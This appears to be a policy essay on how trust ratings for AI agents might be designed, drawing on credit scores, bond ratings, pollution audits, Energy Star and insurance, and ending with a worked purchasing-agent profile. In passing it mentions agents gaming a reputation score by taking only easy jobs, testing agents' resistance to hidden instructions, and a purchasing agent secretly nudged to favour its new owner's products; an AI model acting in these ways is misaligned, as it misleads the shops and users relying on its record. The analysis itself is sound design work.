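| System | Evidence | Verdict | Payment | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO score | Lenders, through the credit bureaus | FICO's formula | Lenders | Borrowers can dispute facts, with legal rights |
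| CVSS | Whoever reports the flaw | The NVD, CISA or the vendor, using FIRST's method | Mostly taxpayers and vendors | Anyone can object, but raters have no duty to act |
| Experian Agent Trust | Experian and its partners | Experian | Companies that query the registry | No appeal route announced |
| AGTP-TRUST | Signed records of an agent's actions | Competing raters | Up to each rater | Up to each rater |
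| Web Bot Auth | The agent's operator | Each website, for itself | Each side bears its own costs | Each website can change its own rules |

Credit bureaus hold the records and FICO, a separate company, writes its formula, so VantageScore could run a rival formula on the same records. But this divides responsibility. A borrower with a wrong entry has to deal with the bureau and the lender that reported it, because FICO can't fix the file. CVSS separates the scoring method from the raters who apply it, so CISA could fill some of the gaps when the NVD fell behind. But a maintainer who thinks a score is wrong, as Stenberg does, can only complain about it.

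### Proving who sent a request

Web Bot Auth, the open method for identifying automated visitors to websites, goes further by issuing no verdict. An operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls. Its agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes that address. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature, as a bank clerk compares a signature with the one on file.

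A valid signature proves only that someone holding a key from that address signed the message. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) warns that it is not evidence of who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorized the request. The IETF working group's charter, *Web Bot Auth*, rules out tracking or assigning reputation, as well as identifying the person behind the agent.

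Keeping the identity check separate from ratings makes raters easy to replace. A shop can keep its own record of each address or buy an opinion from any rater, and it can change raters without affecting the identity check. Several rival network companies already use this method. Their adoption suggests that competitors find a neutral check easier to accept than someone else's score, but it isn't evidence that the method reduces fraud.

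The protocol has considerable drawbacks. A shop that an agent has cheated cannot use it to warn the next shop, which is the problem a trust score is supposed to solve. An agent with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again with a new one. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want to be recognized.

Stolen keys are another weakness, because the protocol has no way to cancel a key immediately. In the draft's example, a shop may keep its copy of an operator's keys for a day, so a thief could keep using a stolen key for up to a day after the operator removed it. The minimum signature also covers the shop's name but not the contents of the order. Anyone who copied that signature could attach it to a different order at the same shop until it expired, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. A shop that takes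 payments should therefore require a signature that covers the order itself.

A neutral method can still be run by companies that aren't neutral. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, objected that Cloudflare's version made Cloudflare both the arbiter and the point of entry. The main Web Bot Auth draft now has one author from Cloudflare and one from Google, but it was still unfinished in September 2026, five months after the group's target date. The draft also doesn't stop a gateway from checking the signature and then applying its own secret score.

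### Who pays for the rating

Lenders pay for FICO scores, so FICO has little reason to inflate borrowers' scores. But the company that issues a bond usually pays the agency that rates it. Investors paid for bond ratings until Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P did the same in July 1974.

The four-year gap lets researchers compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bond before and after S&P changed who paid for its ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) examines corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's before the switch, but S&P's then rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, and it occurred only where S&P had more to gain or the issuer had more reason to want a better rating. The increase saved the typical issuer about $51,000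 a year in interest, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

This is good evidence that payment by issuers raised ratings, but a higher rating may also be more accurate, because an issuer that pays an agency may show it confidential plans and accounts. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that the agencies' more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits, and that agencies became relatively better at predicting default after they started charging issuers.

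Later studies have had mixed results on whether investor-paid agencies produce better ratings than issuer-paid ones. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Rapid Ratings, which is paid by subscribers, spotted default risk sooner than issuer-paid Moody's and ranked borrowers better. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) found that S&P, which is paid by issuers, was stricter and more accurate than investor-paid Egan-Jones, while Fitch, also paid by issuers, was more lenient than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. The two payment models have coexisted for decades, and *The Design and Business Models of Financial Ratings* (2026) takes this as a sign that each has benefits the other lacks.

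Like a bond issuer, an agent's operator has the best evidence about what is being rated. A rater paid by operators might see complete logs, while one paid by shops might see only chargebacks. I expect the operator-paid rater's scores to be better informed but somewhat too high, though nobody has yet compared the two for agents.

### Auditors that factories couldn't choose

Who picks the rater may matter more than who pays. In Gujarat, India, factories with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. A factory could reportedly buy an audit report for $200–300, less than it cost to take the measurements, even though auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and risked losing their licences for inaccurate reports.

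Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and 473 factories. For a random half of the factories, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned the auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work.
- An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
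- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how well the two sets of readings agreed.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut that rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The factories also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out.

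The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't establish which mattered most. Random rechecks could still be a strong deterrent if faking is penalized when caught. If an auditor fakes ten readings, and each has an independent 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance that none is rechecked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Somebody has to run the pool and pay for the rechecks. Gujarat had a regulator with the power to close factories. Agent scores have no such regulator, though a card network or a large marketplace could fill that role by refusing agents whose operators won't accept their assigned auditor.

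### The petrol-powered alarm clock

Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, is an example of a verdict based on evidence that nobody checked. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programs for Congress, set up four fake companies and sought the label for 20 products that didn't exist.

| Outcome | Products |
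|---|---|
| Certified | 15 |
| Rejected | 2 |
| No answer by the end of the investigation | 3 |

One of the certified products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Another was a room air cleaner, pictured on the fake company's website as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. A computer monitor got its label within 30 minutes. Real businesses then found two of the fake companies on Energy Star's list and contacted them to buy products.

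The alarm clock got through an automated system that flagged products for human review only if their numbers looked unusual. Its efficiency figures were plausible, so officials thought it likely that nobody had read its description. A trust score that software computes from an operator's own figures could fail in the same way.

The program required independent verification for only four of the 20 products. For two of these, officials checked with the outside body, found it had no record of the product, and rejected the application. For the air cleaner, officials accepted an email from the fake company saying that the product met the safety standard, and never contacted the laboratory. The fourth application got no answer. Requiring a certificate therefore helped only when someone contacted the body that was supposed to have issued it.

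The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was already planning changes, which took effect in 2011. ACHR News' *EPA Names AHRI an Energy Star Certifier* (2011) reported that new products needed approval from an EPA-recognized certifier before they could carry the Energy Star label. EPA's *Third-Party Certification* rules also require a recognized laboratory to test each product first.

Certifiers keep testing products after they go on sale. *ENERGY STAR Testing and Verification* gives a target of testing at least 10% of certified basic models. EPA can nominate up to half of the products a certifier retests, and the certifier picks the rest at random, so a manufacturer can't know which ones to prepare.

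The best evidence for the reform comes from the original investigation, in which both applications that officials checked with an outside body failed. Repeating the whole covert test under the new rules would provide better evidence, but nobody seems to have published such a test. The new system is much bigger, with more than 20 certifiers and 500 laboratories, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Certification*. Manufacturers choose and pay their certifiers, which creates the same conflict of interest as in bond ratings. The random retests may limit the damage, although the Gujarat experiment didn't test rechecks on their own.

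A consumer group could cheaply run a similar test of agent raters. It could register 20 fake agents with made-up records and publish how many of them each rater scored as trustworthy.

### Principles without an inspector

Companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard rate other companies' computer security by scanning their systems from the internet. Customers and insurers buy the ratings, and the rated company may never have asked for one. An AI agent's operator is in a similar position to the rated company.

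After complaints about errors in security ratings, the US Chamber of Commerce published the *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* in June 2017, with support from rating firms and large companies that use the ratings. Under the principles, raters should explain their methods, let companies challenge a rating and supply corrections, and check their ratings against data. They should also give notice before changing a formula and keep confidential anything a company reveals during a dispute. Whether a company buys a rater's products should have no direct effect on its rating.

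These rules are sensible, and the one requiring notice would be easy to forget. Without it, a change to the rater's formula could lower a supplier's rating overnight to below the level a contract requires.

Rating firms say they follow the principles, but no public audit seems to have tested this. Gujarat's auditors also had good rules on paper. An auditor could measure compliance by recording known errors in a sample of ratings, disputing them, and publishing how long each firm took to correct them. Until someone does this, the principles are better evidence of what raters think they should do than of what they do.

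### Certificates with an insurer behind them

An insurer has a stronger reason than most raters to check whether a certificate is reliable, because it pays when a certified product fails. US insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories for this reason in the 1890s, when faulty electrical wiring was causing fires. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies the idea to AI agents and is the basis for ElevenLabs' insurance policy.

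Insurance claims would also supply some of the outcome data that agent scores lack. A claim needs a date, an amount and a definition of what went wrong. After a few thousand policies, an insurer could compare certified agents with uncertified ones and see which tests predicted losses.

A company that sells insurance policies to certified agents also has reasons to prefer a lax standard. It has more customers if more agents pass, and it has less reason to be strict if it earns a commission while another insurer bears the losses. Serious failures are rare, so a lax standard could look profitable for years, until a fault in a widely used model produced thousands of claims at once.

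An insurer also cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. Suppose a failure would do $5 million of damage, the policy pays at most $1 million, and the victims bear the rest. An extra test costs $30,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of failure from 2% to 1%. The test would reduce expected damage by $50,000 a year, but it would reduce the insurer's expected payout by only $10,000, which is less than the test costs.

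| | Average saving per year | Worth $30,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $50,000 | Yes |
| The insurer alone | $10,000 | No |

The insurer could afford a discount of only about $10,000 for passing the test, so an operator that looked only at its own costs would skip the test. Higher policy limits would help, and so would laws that made operators pay for all the damage. A merchant who sees an agent's certificate should at least ask what the policy covers and how much it pays.

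### Assessors inside the AI companies

In October and November 2026, two AI companies gave some outside assessors access that raters usually lack.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

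Giving up the veto is progress for Anthropic, which had held one over METR's earlier review. Using the same assessor at both companies could also make their results easier to compare.

Anthropic likens the METR staff to resident bank examiners, the government officials who work inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, because a bank has to let its examiners in, and they can demand records and their agency can order changes. METR works at Anthropic by agreement, and its main power is to publish what it finds.

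Delays in publication could be as damaging as redactions because models change so quickly. A report on Mythos 5.1 that came out three months late would have described a model that Anthropic had already replaced. A shop that wanted to use such reports would need each one to include the model version, the dates of the work and the kinds of evidence the company had removed.

### A profile instead of a score

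Embedded assessors write reports, which a checkout system can't read in a few hundred milliseconds. As a compromise, several authors propose giving software a short profile with separate entries for different kinds of trust.

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, the public record of what an agent has done, from trust, a private judgement that each relying party makes for a particular task. An agent can have an excellent reputation and still not be trusted with a job where mistakes would do serious harm. They suggest that an agent carry signed credentials, each from a named issuer and for a specific skill, such as translating legal documents. This would also make it easier to spot an agent that has improved its general score by accepting only easy jobs, because a credential for a hard skill requires evidence of hard jobs.

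*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adds a rating of the evidence. An agent has a separate "card" for each type of work, and every result on the card has a grade for how thoroughly someone checked it. The paper's example is a marketplace where a customer needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million.

| | Agent α | Agent β |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging jobs | 500, with 92% success | 50, with 88% success |
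| Security audits | 10 | 30, with 85% success |
| Who checked the audits | Automated scanners | Human experts |

A single score would probably rank α higher, because it has a longer record and a higher success rate. The security card ranks β higher because it excludes debugging and gives an expert's check more weight than a scanner's. Agent α could still get a smaller audit, or put up money it would lose if it did the job badly.

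Splitting a record into cards by task leaves less data for each estimate, a drawback the example does not show. With 500 jobs, α's 92% success rate at debugging is accurate to within about 2.4 percentage points. With only 30 audits, β's true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 94%. A rough estimate for the relevant task is usually more useful than a precise one across all tasks, but every new card starts empty, so new agents will find it harder to get started. Chishti and colleagues list this difficulty as an open problem, along with collusion between agents and the people who check them, and have not yet tested the design.

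The essay from theCUBE Research that warned about credit bureaus for agents proposes five questions in place of one score. Three cover identity, authority and conduct. The other two ask whose systems and laws the agent depends on (control) and who answers for a failure (recourse). An agent would get a level for each question, and each relying party would set its own minimums. The essay describes identity as largely solved and says that nobody yet supplies control or recourse.

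The author's company sells services in both recourse and control, which is a reason to discount the claim that these are the important gaps. Recourse still deserves a place because credit disputes have gone so badly. Control matters to a European bank that doesn't want to depend on an American registry, but probably not to a shop selling headphones.

The essay's best idea is a rule that nobody should both supply the evidence for an entry and judge it. FICO follows this rule because its data comes from the bureaus, but VantageScore breaks it because the bureaus own VantageScore. A vendor that scores flaws in its own software also breaks the rule, and Experian's registry would too. Strict enforcement might go too far, since VantageScore has brought useful competition, but a profile could at least mark the entries where one company did both.

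### Will users turn the profile back into one number?

One objection is that relying parties will ignore the entries and use a total, as most CVSS users do. If a rater refuses to publish a total, someone else can calculate one and sell it.

Even supporters of profiles revert to single numbers. Tomašev and colleagues argue for separate credentials, but they also suggest giving an agent standing permission for routine tasks if its "reputation score" is above a threshold, and withdrawing its access if that score suddenly drops.

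A profile does have to end in one decision, because a shop either accepts an order or it doesn't, but that decision doesn't require an average. Software can check each entry against a minimum and still answer yes or no in milliseconds, and a superb memory then can't make up for a missing permission. CISA's patching directive already sets deadlines directly from four answers, without combining them into a total.

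Minimums have a cost of their own, which grows with the number of entries. Suppose each of five checks wrongly fails 5% of good agents, and the errors are independent:

Share of good agents that fail at least one check = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

A shop that turned away nearly a quarter of its honest customers would soon go back to using an average. It would do better to set only a few minimums and respond to most failures by asking a person instead of refusing the order.

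Defaults will probably decide whether profiles work, because most organizations will use whatever settings their gateway comes with. A gateway that sets sensible minimums for each score in a profile could do more for profiles than any standard, but one that adds the scores into a total would prove the critics right.

### One purchasing agent, checked five ways

A hypothetical agent that buys office equipment for a dental practice wants to order a $3,200 printer from a wholesaler that has never dealt with it. The wholesaler has set five minimum requirements, two of them expressed as 95% upper bounds on a failure rate, calculated as in the rule of three.

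| Entry | Wholesaler's minimum | The agent's profile | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Valid signature covering the order | Valid | Pass |
| Authority | Signed permission for this purchase | Office equipment, up to $5,000 | Pass |
| Conduct | No more than 1% of orders wrong | 1 wrong in 600, so at most 0.79% | Pass |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | No more than 2% of attacks succeed | 0 in 120 tests, so at most 2.5% | Fail |
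| Recourse | Insurance of at least $50,000 | $100,000 | Pass |

The agent has never failed a test for hidden instructions, but it has taken too few. Averaging this entry with the four good ones would hide that gap. The wholesaler's software instead holds the order and asks the practice manager to confirm it, which takes a minute and doesn't penalize the agent for its short record.

The operator then asks for more tests. A central pool, which charges every operator the same fee, picks the tester at random, and a different tester repeats a sample of the tests. Thirty more clean tests bring the total to 150 and lower the upper bound to 2%, so the agent passes.

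The conduct and resistance entries expire after 90 days, or as soon as the operator changes the model or the agent's tools. The wholesaler checks identity and authority with every order. If a new model arrives on day 40, the old record stays visible but no longer counts towards the minimum. At 20 orders a day, the new version needs 15 days without a mistake to reach 300 clean orders and an upper bound of 1% on its error rate. Until then, a person confirms its larger purchases.

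A change of owner must end the profile too. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) describes a supplier that buys a purchasing agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. The agent's signatures would still be valid, and few customers would notice for months. Sine, an executive at GoDaddy, which helped develop the Agent Name Service, says the service would let a business check for a change of ownership. The check would work only if new owners had to declare themselves.

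Suppose that, before any of these changes, another shop wrongly reports one of the agent's 600 orders as unauthorized. Two failures in 600 give an upper bound of 1.05%, so that one false report pushes the agent below the wholesaler's minimum.

The operator gets a notice listing the shop, the order and the evidence, and replies with the signed permission for that purchase. The rater marks the entry as disputed the same day. An adjudicator who works for neither the rater nor the shop has ten working days to decide. The operator pays a deposit, refunded if it wins, to discourage the mass challenges that credit bureaus complain about.

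Here the permission clearly covers the order. The adjudicator removes the report, the upper bound returns to 0.79%, and the rater sends the correction to every shop that received the wrong figure. The shop that filed the report gets an entry on its own record, so raters can give less weight to its future reports if adjudicators keep removing them.
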